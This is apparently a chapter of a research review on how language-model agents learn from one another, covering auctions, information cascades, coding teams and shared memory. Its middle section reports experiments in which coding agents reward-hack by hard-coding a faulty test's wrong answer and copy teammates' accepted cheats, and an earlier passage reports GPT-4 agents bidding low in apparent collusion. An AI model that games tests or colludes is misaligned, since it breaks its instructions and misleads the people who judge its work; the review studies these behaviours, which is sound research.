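Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, had language models bid in many kinds of auction. Their common-value auctions followed the Kagel and Levin design, with groups of four to seven GPT-4o agents. The table shows the winner's average profit and how often the winner made a profit.

| Bidders | First-price: average profit | First-price: profitable wins | Second-price: average profit | Second-price: profitable wins |
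|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | 1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

In first-price auctions, winners lost money on average at every group size. In second-price auctions, they lost money only with six or seven bidders.

The negative profits are better evidence of the winner's curse than the fall in profits as groups grow. The fall alone is not a sign of the curse, because perfect bidders in a first-price auction would earn about 2*e*/(*n* + 1), which also falls as bidders join.

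People show a similar pattern, but experience makes a large difference. According to Kagel and Levin's survey, inexperienced people lost an average of $2.57 in their first nine first-price auctions and made a profit in only 17% of them. Those who had taken part in at least one earlier experiment of this kind earned $4.32 per auction in groups of three or four, and lost $0.54 in groups of six or seven. GPT-4o lost money even with four bidders, so it looks more like the inexperienced people. It also had less chance to learn than they did. Shah and colleagues' main experiments were single auctions, whereas the inexperienced people had practice rounds with feedback.

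Shah and colleagues give different human results, a loss of $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven, which they attribute to the 1986 study. These figures are hard to reconcile with that study's own summary, in which groups of three or four bid close to the equilibrium.

Some of GPT-4o's common-value losses may come from a general tendency to overbid in first-price auctions, so it is also unclear how much comes from ignoring what winning reveals. The researchers also ran private-value auctions, in which bidders know exactly what the item is worth to them, so winning can't change their estimate. In the first-price version, 86% of GPT-4o's errors were bids above the equilibrium.

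In second-price auctions with private values, by contrast, 81% of GPT-4o's errors were bids that were too low. This tendency may have hidden the winner's curse in the common-value auctions. If four bidders each bid their own estimate in a second-price common-value auction, the winner would lose money on average. GPT-4o's winners made a small profit, so the agents must have bid below their estimates. They may have understood what winning implied, or they may simply tend to bid low in this format.

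A researcher could help separate these explanations by asking an agent what it expects the item to be worth, then asking again assuming its bid wins. A fully cursed agent would give the same answer both times.

The newest of the five models in the study, GPT-5-mini, bid within 1.4% of the ideal in sealed auctions with private values but made large errors with common values. It evidently understood the auction rules, which makes a problem with inference more likely. But the researchers scored common-value auctions by profit and private-value ones by the bids themselves, so the two error rates aren't directly comparable. Nobody appears to have published common-value results for newer models.

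Shah and colleagues also ran ascending auctions, but only with private values. They told only some agents when others dropped out, and found no significant difference in how close the agents' exit prices were to their values. Ignoring the drop-outs was correct here, because an agent that knows its own value should stay in until the price reaches it. Ignoring them would be a mistake with common values, but no published study appears to have tested language models in a common-value auction with visible drop-outs. Such a test would show whether models can learn from rivals' moves when they see them and don't have to imagine them in advance.

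### Learning from a lost auction

A losing bidder can learn from the winning price. Suppose the five bidders with estimates from 84 to 100 each bid 12 below their estimate in a first-price auction. The winning bid is 88, so the losers can work out that the winner's estimate was 100. They shouldn't adopt that estimate, because the highest of five is usually too high. The bidder who estimated 84 should raise their estimate to about 91. The new estimate comes too late for the item just sold, but it would help if a neighbouring oil tract came up for sale next.

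When the items are unrelated, the prices at which a bidder loses mainly show how high rivals tend to bid. How much a bidder can learn depends on what the seller reveals. As *Learning to Bid in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Budgets* (2023) explains, Google's ad exchange tells all bidders, winners and losers, the lowest bid that would have won. Other sellers tell only the losers.

*The Role of Transparency in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Unknown Valuations* (2023) considers a bidder who learns what an item is worth only by winning it. If a losing bidder learns only that it lost, no method can guarantee that its average shortfall per round, compared with the best fixed way of bidding, will shrink towards zero, because the bidder may never find the best bid. When the seller reveals more about the competing bids, the total shortfall over *T* rounds can grow as slowly as *T*<sup>2/3</sup>,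 so the average per round halves each time the number of rounds increases eightfold.

The seller might also lie. In *Do Not Trust The Auctioneer* (2026), losing bidders hear the real highest competing bid or a fake one from the seller, whichever is higher. A bidder who offered 50 and hears that the winning bid was 80 can conclude only that the real one was between 50 and 80. A bidder who takes the report literally could overpay next time.

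Experiments give little evidence that language models learn from past bids. Shah and colleagues had GPT-4o play 15 rounds with private values and showed it every bid from earlier rounds. In first-price auctions, its bids were about 25% away from the ideal in both the first five rounds and the last five. In second-price auctions, they were 13% away at first and 14% away at the end.

The experiment's design weakens this evidence against learning. The prompt told the agents not to assume that patterns would repeat. In the second-price auctions, the best bid was always the agent's own value, so knowing rivals' past bids couldn't help an agent bid better. In the first-price auctions, the researchers measured how far bids were from the equilibrium, but an agent whose rivals don't play the equilibrium may do better by moving away from it too.

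In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran longer auctions in which two GPT-4 agents bid against each other for 300 rounds. The item was always worth the same known amount to both, so there was no winner's curse. After each round, the agents learned what bid would have been enough to win, and their prompts included the last 100 rounds.

One phrase in the instructions had a large effect on profits. Agents told that lower bids lead to higher profits each earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per round, while agents told that higher bids win more often each earned 0.6%. Since one agent wins each round, these profits imply an average price of about 77% of the item's value in the first case and 99% in the second.

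An agent that knew its rival kept bidding around 77% could have bid slightly more and won almost every round, roughly doubling its profit until the rival reacted. The agents may have failed to use the reported prices this way, or they may have held back to avoid a bidding war. Fish and colleagues interpret the low bids as a form of collusion. In separate experiments where agents set product prices, the researchers inserted text about avoiding a price war into an agent's reasoning, and its prices rose. They also repeated a pricing experiment with GPT-5.2 and again found prices above the competitive level, but the auction results come only from GPT-4 in March 2024.

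## Choosing after others: following, copying and inferring

People who choose one after another can see what earlier people chose, unlike bidders in a sealed auction, who have to guess what their rivals know. Economists have worked out how much each person should learn from those earlier choices. Even when everyone reasons well, the group can stop learning after two choices.

### How a cascade starts

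Suppose one of two answers, A or B, is right, and each is equally likely at the start. People answer in turn. Each person gets a private signal that points to the right answer two times in three, and sees the earlier answers but not the signals behind them. They gain only by being right.

Nora goes first and chooses A. She has only her signal to guide her, so the others can infer that her signal was A, which makes the odds 2:1 in favour of A.

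Omar goes second. If his signal is A, he chooses A. If it is B, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin. He would choose A with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6 if A is right, and 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 if B is right. He chooses A, which multiplies the odds that A is right by 5/4, to 5:2.

Pia's signal points to B. That halves the odds on A to 5:4, so A still has a 5/9 chance of being right, and she should choose it. She would also have chosen A if her signal had pointed to A, so the next person learns nothing from her choice. That person is in the same position as Pia, and so is everyone after.

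*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defined a cascade as a situation in which a person's action doesn't depend on their private signal. Abhijit Banerjee independently described much the same effect that year and called it herd behaviour.

Cascades start quickly and are often wrong. With these signals, a cascade starts with the third person 7 times in 9. By Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula, it settles on the right answer 5 times in 7, or 71% of the time, hardly better than the 67% a person could manage alone. If people in Omar's position follow their own signal instead of tossing a coin, the figure rises to 80%, according to a formula in *Observational Learning with a Budget* (Wu, Poojary and Berry, 2025). By contrast, if 101 people showed each other their signals, the majority would be right more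 than 99.9% of the time.

In the agreement theorems, two people who keep announcing their probabilities end up agreeing. Here each person reveals only a single choice, so most of what the group knows stays private.

Cascades are also fragile. Suppose 100 people in a row have chosen A, and then someone publishes one extra signal favoring B. The 98 people after Omar added no evidence, so the public odds for A are still 5:2, and the new signal cuts them to 5:4. For the next person whose own signal favors B, the odds are 5:8, so that person should choose B.

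### Telling inference from copying

Pia would choose A whether she worked out the odds or just copied the last person. To tell which she did, you need a case where the two methods lead to different choices.

Suppose ten people have chosen A, and the eleventh has an unusually good signal, right four times in five, that favors B. The ten choices give odds of only 5:2 for A, and the signal gives odds of 4:1 for B, so B is the better answer, with combined odds of 8:5. Someone who copies will choose A, and so will someone who tries to infer from the choices but treats all ten as independent evidence. A fully cursed player, who learns nothing about others' information from their moves, will choose B, but would also do so with a weak signal. An agent shows that it understands the situation by following the crowd when its signal is ordinary and going against the crowd when its signal is this good.

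### People trust their own signal too much

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran the first laboratory test, published in 1997 as *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. They reported that cascades usually formed when the theory predicted them. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested experimentally whether people were updating by Bayes' rule. They found little sign of it, and the rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better.

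*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 such experiments. Weizsäcker identified the better choice by how often each answer had turned out to be right in a given situation, so the test didn't assume that earlier participants had reasoned well. On average, people went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were higher than 2:1, although anything above 1:1 would have justified it. Most people failed to follow others when that was the better choice.

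In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on that paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) argued that its method understated how well people chose. Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the data, but the participants had been told the true accuracy. Using the true values and a slightly different collection of about 30,700 decisions, they found that people made the better choice 60% of the time when it meant contradicting their own signal, compared with Weizsäcker's 44%, and 92% of the time when it meant following their own signal. The average person switched at odds of about 1.6:1, which still shows a bias, but a smaller one than Weizsäcker found.

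At odds of 5:4, Pia would be below either threshold, so a typical participant in her place would choose B. This mistake lowers her chance of being right only slightly, from 5/9 to 4/9. It also helps the people after her, because a choice that follows a private signal reveals that signal to anyone who knows that participants tend to choose this way.

Following others can also help when their choices add no new evidence, a benefit that the theory leaves out. Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, had groups of eight people guess over 20 rounds whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls. In one condition, everyone saw every ball the group had drawn. In another, they also saw everyone's earlier guesses. People who saw the guesses did better, even though the guesses contained no new evidence about the urn. They relied on the guesses mainly when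 the numbers of red and green balls were close, so one likely explanation is that other people had done the counting for them.

### Nine models with advisers

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) adapts the cascade design to language models. The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all well behind today's best. Each model acted as a doctor choosing between two diagnoses, a lawyer predicting acquittal or conviction, and an analyst sorting start-ups into two kinds of investment. In each role, it received one piece of private evidence, such as a symptom, and the opinions of one to three advisers, described as humans or AIs. It then reasoned step by step, chose an answer and stated its confidence.

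Within each task, the private evidence and each adviser were equally accurate: 66.7% in the medical task, 55% in the legal task and 70% in the investment task. The researchers estimated a weight for each source, based on how much it moved the model's log-odds. A weight of 1 matches Bayes' rule, a lower weight means the model relied on the source too little, and a higher weight means it relied on the source too much.

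| Task | Accuracy of each source | Weight on own evidence | Weight on each adviser | Chose own side when the evidence was balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 61% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 40% |

The models gave other people's opinions too little weight in the investment and medical tasks, and too much in the legal task, where the evidence was weakest. They gave their own evidence too little weight in all three tasks. Human and AI advisers had almost exactly the same influence.

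The researchers think that the models mostly treat advice as evidence, but that high uncertainty pushes them towards agreeing for the sake of agreeing, as it does with people. The size of the effect gives some reason to doubt that explanation. Converted back into probabilities, the weights show that the models treated an adviser with a stated accuracy of 55% as if they were right about 58% of the time, a 66.7% adviser as 61%, and a 70% adviser as 65%. A model that was not sensitive enough to the stated accuracy, and treated every adviser as moderately reliable, would produce the same pattern without any tendency to conform.

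The choices with balanced evidence don't show whether uncertainty was the cause either. Both answers were equally likely to be right, so siding with the advisers was not a mistake, and the models differed widely from one another. The three tasks also differed in subject, not just accuracy. Changing only the accuracy within a single story would answer the question.

When one answer had just one more piece of evidence in its favour, as when two advisers contradict the model's own evidence, the models chose that answer 94% of the time in the medical and legal tasks and 85% in the investment task. With stronger evidence, they did so almost every time. These results look much better than those of people in cascade experiments, but the models had an easier task. The prompt told them how accurate each adviser was, and the advisers had not seen each other's opinions. They only had to add up independent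 evidence, while people in cascade experiments have to work out which earlier choices reveal anything.

A live sequence is a harder test because the agents produce the evidence themselves. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents choose items from a shared catalogue one after another, and their recommendations become the popularity counts that later agents see. The researchers run several copies of this setup with the same model and items, plus a version in which agents choose independently. If an item becomes popular in one copy but not in another, early choices must have made the difference, since its quality was the same in both. As the title indicates, the researchers conclude that these systems are prone to herding.

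### A theorem about herding agents

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, proved a version of the cascade result for agents that use language models. In their design, the language model turns a text, such as a product review, into a simple observation. A separate program then uses Bayes' rule to combine this observation with the earlier agents' actions, and picks the best action.

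They proved that a sequence of such agents starts a cascade after finitely many steps, even if each agent also shares a limited number of its private observations. They illustrated the theorem with tasks such as identifying hate speech and judging product quality. They also derived rules for delaying the herd, in which a central controller or a system of incentives decides how long agents should keep revealing their private observations. The delay makes the group more accurate but reduces privacy. Under certain assumptions, the best rule is to switch once the shared belief crosses a threshold.

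The theorem depends on the Bayesian program, and the language model only supplies the signals. The theorem shows that having better reasoners choose in turn doesn't prevent herding, because herding results from correct reasoning about limited information. It doesn't show that a language model that weighs the evidence itself will behave the same way. A model that always followed its own evidence would never join a cascade, and a model that copied others would herd from the second choice on.

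Classical theories of social learning assume that people take account of everything they see. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that language model agents don't, and develops a model that separates what an agent could see from what actually influenced it.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

In the cascade theory, people don't see the outcomes of earlier choices, so Pia never learns whether Nora was right. Coding agents often do see outcomes, because the software they share may record which submissions passed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to study what they do with such a record.

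Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests had a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents were told not to write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report that the test was faulty. A cheating agent passed the faulty test, for example by returning the expected wrong answer for that input. This is a form of reward hacking, getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

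In the team experiments, agents could also open a file with the code teammates submitted in the previous round. Most versions labelled each submission "accepted" or "rejected", depending on whether it had passed the visible tests.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In live teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents may be more likely to cheat on some problems than on others, which would affect this comparison, so Vaid also planted the same cheat in the record and changed only what surrounded it. The table collects results from several experiments with one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

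| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty team record | 6% |
| No record, but a sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, without labels or that sentence | 64% |
| A cheat marked accepted | 96% |
| A cheat marked accepted, then reversed by an audit that penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

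Rejection thus reduced cheating but didn't stop it, since more than half of the agents still cheated when the automatic label was "rejected". An AI reviewer that read the code did better, approving only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

The second row of the table is a closer comparison for the 94%, because the agents who rarely cheated alone had not read the sentence about acceptance. Of the gpt-5.6-luna agents who read that sentence and saw no cheats in the record, 44% cheated, and one accepted cheat raised this to 96%. The same change raised gpt-4.1's rate from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%.

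### Did the agents ignore the outcome?

Agents were far more likely to copy the same code when it was marked accepted than when it was marked rejected, reversed by an audit or left unlabelled. So they were not just copying what a teammate did and ignoring the outcome, as these results might seem to show.

Vaid also showed some agents a record of six honest teammates whose correct code had failed the faulty test. These agents had no cheating to copy, but 14% of them cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. Apparently some agents learned from their teammates' failures that honest work would not pass, and cheated as a result.

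Vaid prefers the explanation that an accepted cheat changes an agent's view of what is allowed, much as people litter more in places where others have littered. The acceptance sentence led many agents to cheat even when there was no teammate to imitate. In their written reasoning, agents often gave the acceptance as their reason. Vaid also trained a probe on the small open model Llama 3.1 8B to measure how closely its internal state resembled its state when told that cheating was permitted. On a scale where 0 is working alone and 1 is explicit permission, the accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the unlabelled one 0.35. That difference is weak evidence, because the margins of error overlap.

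The agents may also have inferred from an accepted cheat that the grader doesn't catch this kind of code, rather than anything about their team's standards. One example is enough to show that, which would explain why the first one had most of the effect. Two more accepted cheats raised the rate only from 86% to 94% for gpt-4.1 and from 58% to 68% for gpt-5.6-terra. An agent whose main goal is to get its work accepted would be reasoning correctly from the record, even though cheating breaks its instructions.

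The record also showed agents how to cheat. This probably helps explain why rejected cheats still spread, but seeing a method alone had a modest effect on agents working by themselves. When these agents saw a working cheat as anonymous code, the number who cheated rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. The cheaters in that experiment all wrote their own code, so they copied the idea but not the text.

All 84 agents cheated when the record attributed an accepted cheat to a teammate, and 72 of 84 still cheated when it presented the same code as the agent's own earlier attempt. Much of the effect may therefore come from seeing an accepted example, whoever wrote it. Gumaan's very small models became more likely to repeat an illegal move after reading that it had failed, which suggests that an example can have some influence even without approval.

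Some agents may have misunderstood the task. An agent that sees a program returning 7 accepted could conclude that 7 is the right answer and that it has misread the problem. When the record included a note that the test was faulty, the share of gpt-4.1 agents that passed it fell from 86% to 44%, and gpt-5.6-terra's share fell from 61% to 32%. But gpt-5.6-luna's share fell only from 95% to 81%, so most of its agents still passed the test after reading that the expected answer was wrong.

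The rejection results are hard to interpret because the automatic rule also rejected correct programs, so the label on the cheat gave an agent no reason to expect honest code to do better. The agent could also run the visible tests and see that the "rejected" cheat passed, which might have made the label look like an error. This could be why the AI reviewer's rejections seem to have worked better than the automatic ones, although the two figures come from different experiments.

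A clearer test would give agents an honest option that visibly succeeds. For example, they could see a teammate's report that the test is faulty, marked "accepted", next to a cheat marked "rejected". An agent that still chose the cheat would be ignoring the outcomes. Researchers could also replace the cheat with a rejected program that is simply wrong. An agent that copied it would be copying in the strict sense, because an agent looking for a way to pass would have no reason to use it.

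### How far the habit carries

If an agent's view of what is allowed has changed, it should cheat on other problems too. In one experiment, agents solved a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the effect depended mostly on the conversation. This fits a change in what the agent thinks is allowed, but the agent could also have reused the method it had just learned.

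Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds, and agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Warnings from honest teammates worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one the system had accepted. When an honest agent instead left a note in the record explaining why it had stopped, the rate of cheating hardly changed.

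Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. This doesn't yet justify ranking models, because in another study cited by Vaid, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether one agent influenced another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that used exploits other agents had suggested on a message board. They probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the suggestions may have reached mostly agents that were cheating anyway.

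## Working teams: partners' messages, edits and facts

In a game, the rules mostly determine what a move can reveal. Agents that share real work also have to decide what to tell each other and adjust their own work to what they hear. Software development is convenient for studying this because tests can show whether the finished pieces work together.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source code libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same version of a program, and each adds a different feature to its own copy of the code. Each agent sees only the description of its own feature. The agents can message each other at any time, and each message automatically appears in the recipient's next prompt. At the end, software merges the two copies and runs the tests for both features, and the pair succeeds only if every test passes.

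The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and the researchers checked that a single program can contain them all. But in 77.3% of tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict, so two agents could each do a good job alone and still break the merged program.

For comparison, the researchers also gave both features to a single agent. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

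| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.9% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6.3% | 4.6% | 3.4% |

Overall, the pairs solved 46% fewer tasks than the single agents, and letting the partners talk made almost no difference. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four. Some decline is inevitable if each agent adds its own feature, but four agents that failed independently of one another would still have succeeded about 47% of the time.

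Part of the gap between one agent and two would remain even if partners never ignored each other, because the single agent reads both descriptions and has nothing to merge, while each member of a pair has to ask for some of that information. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) contrasts the agents with human colleagues, but the researchers didn't test any human pairs, so it is unclear how much worse people would do in pairs than alone under the same conditions.

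### Told of a change, and building as if nothing had changed

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which helped them avoid conflicting edits. With an ordinary merge, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9% to 20.4%. But the benchmark's software also tries to repair conflicting edits, and the advantage disappeared after that step.

In one logged run, two agents were extending a function that sorts items into groups. The first was adding an option to treat capital and small letters as different, and the second was adding an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. The first option was supposed to be off unless the user turned it on, but the second agent reported that it was on by default, and neither noticed the mistake. Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents can agree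 on where to edit but neglect what the code should do. Their prompt may have encouraged this, since it included instructions to prevent merge conflicts by giving exact file paths and line numbers, but little about agreeing on how the features should behave.

The researchers also read 50 failed runs and assigned each one a main cause:

- **Expectation (42%).** One agent has clearly explained what it is doing, and the other carries on as if that work weren't happening.
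- **Commitment (32%).** An agent doesn't do what it promised, or says it has made a change that is missing from the merged code.
- **Communication (26%).** The agents never exchange the information they need, for example because one doesn't answer a direct question.

These percentages stand for 21, 16 and 13 runs, so another sample could easily put them in a different order.

In one log, agent A was changing a function called `edit_file` to handle several files at once. A told B that it had renamed the function `edit_files` and that the new version built commands for multiple files. B replied that it would continue "based on the current state I see", in which the function was still `edit_file`, and wrote code that inserted one file name into a command. After the merge, B's code received a list of names and treated it as a single name. The command failed because no file had that name.

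B was right about its own copy of the code, which didn't include A's change, but it shouldn't have relied on that copy because the tests would run on the merged program. B's prompt included A's message, so missing input can't explain the failure. The log doesn't show whether B expected the function to keep its old form (an observation-belief gap) or accepted what A said and built for the old form anyway (a belief-action gap). Asking B what the function would accept after the merge, just before it wrote its code, would help to distinguish the two.

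Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible. Models learn to be wary of claims they can't check, which is sensible when a user might be trying to mislead them. But an agent working in its own copy of the code can't check what its partner says about the partner's copy. If that explanation is right, seeing a partner's code should help more than getting more messages about it.

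### Reruns with newer models

In May 2026, the CooperBench (2026) project reran the full benchmark with GPT-5.5 and added versions in which agents could share code. In one version, either agent could pull the other's changes into its own copy. This created a new problem in 32% of pairs, where both agents handed in identical code. According to the project, each agent pulled the other's work until both had the solution to one feature and neither had the solution to the other. As in the group number search, both agents reacted to each other in the same way at the same time. In another version, a lead agent combined the pieces and turned most of the conflicts into passes. Most failures in this version happened because the lead's combined code was broken or incomplete.

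In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of the pairs. One agent alone solved 26, while two agents with the benchmark's standard set-up solved 13, so this newer model also solved half as many with a partner. Two agents using the researchers' system, which turns lessons from past problems into rules that software enforces, solved 28. That is too close to 26 to show that two agents were better than one, but it is a large improvement on 13.

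Du and colleagues also excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 pairs as broken. If those pairs were also unsolvable in the original experiment, GPT-5 solved about 67% of the valid tasks alone and 39% with a partner. Both scores would be higher than reported, but the proportional drop from working with a partner would be the same.

Teams sometimes do better than single agents. On ten larger software projects, Du and colleagues found that an ordinary team of eight agents completed 16.0% of the groups of related requirements, compared with 8.2% for a single agent. The team's models processed 13 times as much text, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from working together.

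### Facts that nobody mentions

A group can go wrong because one member holds a useful fact and never mentions it. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025; ICML 2026) introduced HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions, to test for this. In each decision, all the agents know some facts, and each agent also has information that nobody else has. The shared facts favour a wrong answer, while all the facts together point to the right one. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

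In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an evacuation. West City is across a bridge, East Town is through a tunnel, and North Hill has a driveway and walking trails. Everyone knows that West City's hotels have supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school without much privacy, with a mudslide across the trails. Each agent also knows one of these facts:

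- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together mean that the bridge will flood, and the last two suggest that the tunnel is blocked. That leaves North Hill, by the driveway. An agent that knows only about the truck has no obvious reason to mention it, unless it considers that someone else might know something that makes it important.

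Li and colleagues tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, all well behind today's best. After discussion, the agents chose the right answer 30.1% of the time on average, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1% in groups and 98.1% as a single agent with all the facts. GPT-5-Nano's groups did no better after discussion than before.

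GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks. The researchers kept a task only if GPT-4.1 agents usually solved it with all the facts and usually failed with only their own facts, before any discussion. They didn't select tasks based on whether groups failed them after discussion, so the selection didn't create the gap. But the shared facts are misleading in every task, so groups would probably do better in ordinary decisions.

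People also struggle with such tasks. According to a meta-analysis described in *Consilience* (2026), human groups spend much more of their discussion on facts everyone has than on facts only one member has. On three of Li and colleagues' tasks, discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people with all the facts scored 60.4%. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts. Discussion closed about half the gap for people and about a third for GPT-4.1.

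To find out where the groups were failing, the researchers made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could combine the facts once they had them, so the groups had failed mainly because facts went unshared. In CooperBench's expectation failures, agents failed even though their partner had already provided the information. The two results are compatible because picking an evacuation site after reading a few extra sentences is much easier than rewriting code to fit a partner's change.

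Telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ raised accuracy on three tasks from 23.3% to only 36.7%, and asking them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. A more structured discussion worked better. In each of two rounds, every agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summed up the evidence and voted. On the same 18 tasks as before, GPT-4.1 reached 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.7%. Because the instructions required agents to mention facts and look for objections, these results don't show that the agents had begun to think about what others might know.

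*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared text chats between people with chats between small models, using a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Model groups averaged 5 to 13 turns of discussion, and human groups averaged 28. When only one member had picked a certain card beforehand, people almost always raised it early, while in model groups it often never came up. The models also followed majorities more often than people did. But the human groups weren't better at keeping a good answer. When exactly one member started out correct, the group's final average was below that member's starting score in 53% to 79% of human groups and 46% to 51% of model groups, depending on how many different answers the group started with.

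### A store that agents did not know they shared

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, November 2026) reports a laboratory experiment that gives evidence in the other direction. The researchers gave four agents short arithmetic problems and a shared store for intermediate results. The prompts described the store as part of each agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents.

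Two of the four problems were halves of a single calculation. In one run, an agent had to add up the digits of 861298, call the result C<sub>B</sub>, and report C<sub>A</sub> × C<sub>B</sub>. Another agent had to add up the digits of 659838, call the result C<sub>A</sub>, and report the same product. Neither had the other's number. The two agents, both running on gpt-6-astra, saved their results to the store, 34 as C<sub>B</sub> and 39 as C<sub>A</sub>. Each then looked at the store again, found the value it was missing, and submitted the correct answer, 1326.

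A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description, without access to the original system, and ran it with the original prompts. The table shows how often any agent read another agent's entry, and how often both partners got the joint answer right. Most figures come from about 50 runs.

| Model | Read another's entry, original | Read another's entry, replication | Both partners correct, original | Both partners correct, replication |
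|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-5.4 | 100% | Too few valid runs | 68% | Too few valid runs |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 78% |
| gpt-5-nano | 92% | 84% | 31% | 16% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 53% | 25% | 24% | 4% |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 6% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 4% | 8% | 0% | 2% |
| gemini-3.7-flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

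In a further test, the researchers gave each gpt-6-astra agent a private store that looked exactly the same. Runs in which both partners were correct fell from 49 to 0 out of 50 in the original system, and from 47 to 0 in the rebuilt one. The agents must therefore have been getting the missing value from each other.

The low rates arose because those models' agents rarely saved anything in the store, not because they ignored what they saw. The agents usually looked there, but their partners had seldom left anything to find. Across both systems, when an agent listed the entries and saw one written by another agent, it then read from the store in 493 of 501 runs. When the researchers put the missing values in the store before the start, both claude-sonnet-5 partners got the answer right in 48 of 50 runs with the original system, and both gemini-3.7-flash partners did so in all 50.

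When the researchers removed the sentence "check your workspace again before submitting" from the prompt, the number of runs in which a gpt-6-astra agent read another agent's entry fell from 50 out of 50 to 1 out of 50 in both systems. The agents looked in the store at the start, when it was empty, and didn't look again after their partner had written something. They also saved their own results less often.

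These agents had an easier job than the groups in HiddenBench, because each knew from the problem exactly what was missing and what it was called. The experiment shows that agents will readily use another's result when they know what they need and where to look, but not that they were reasoning about a partner. An agent could look up C<sub>A</sub> without suspecting that anyone else existed, perhaps taking the entry for its own earlier work. The agents also didn't accept every entry. One agent had saved 52 as its answer to a separate problem, and another then overwrote it with 77. The first agent read the 77, noted that it was incorrect, and submitted 52.

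### Replacing messages with records that software checks

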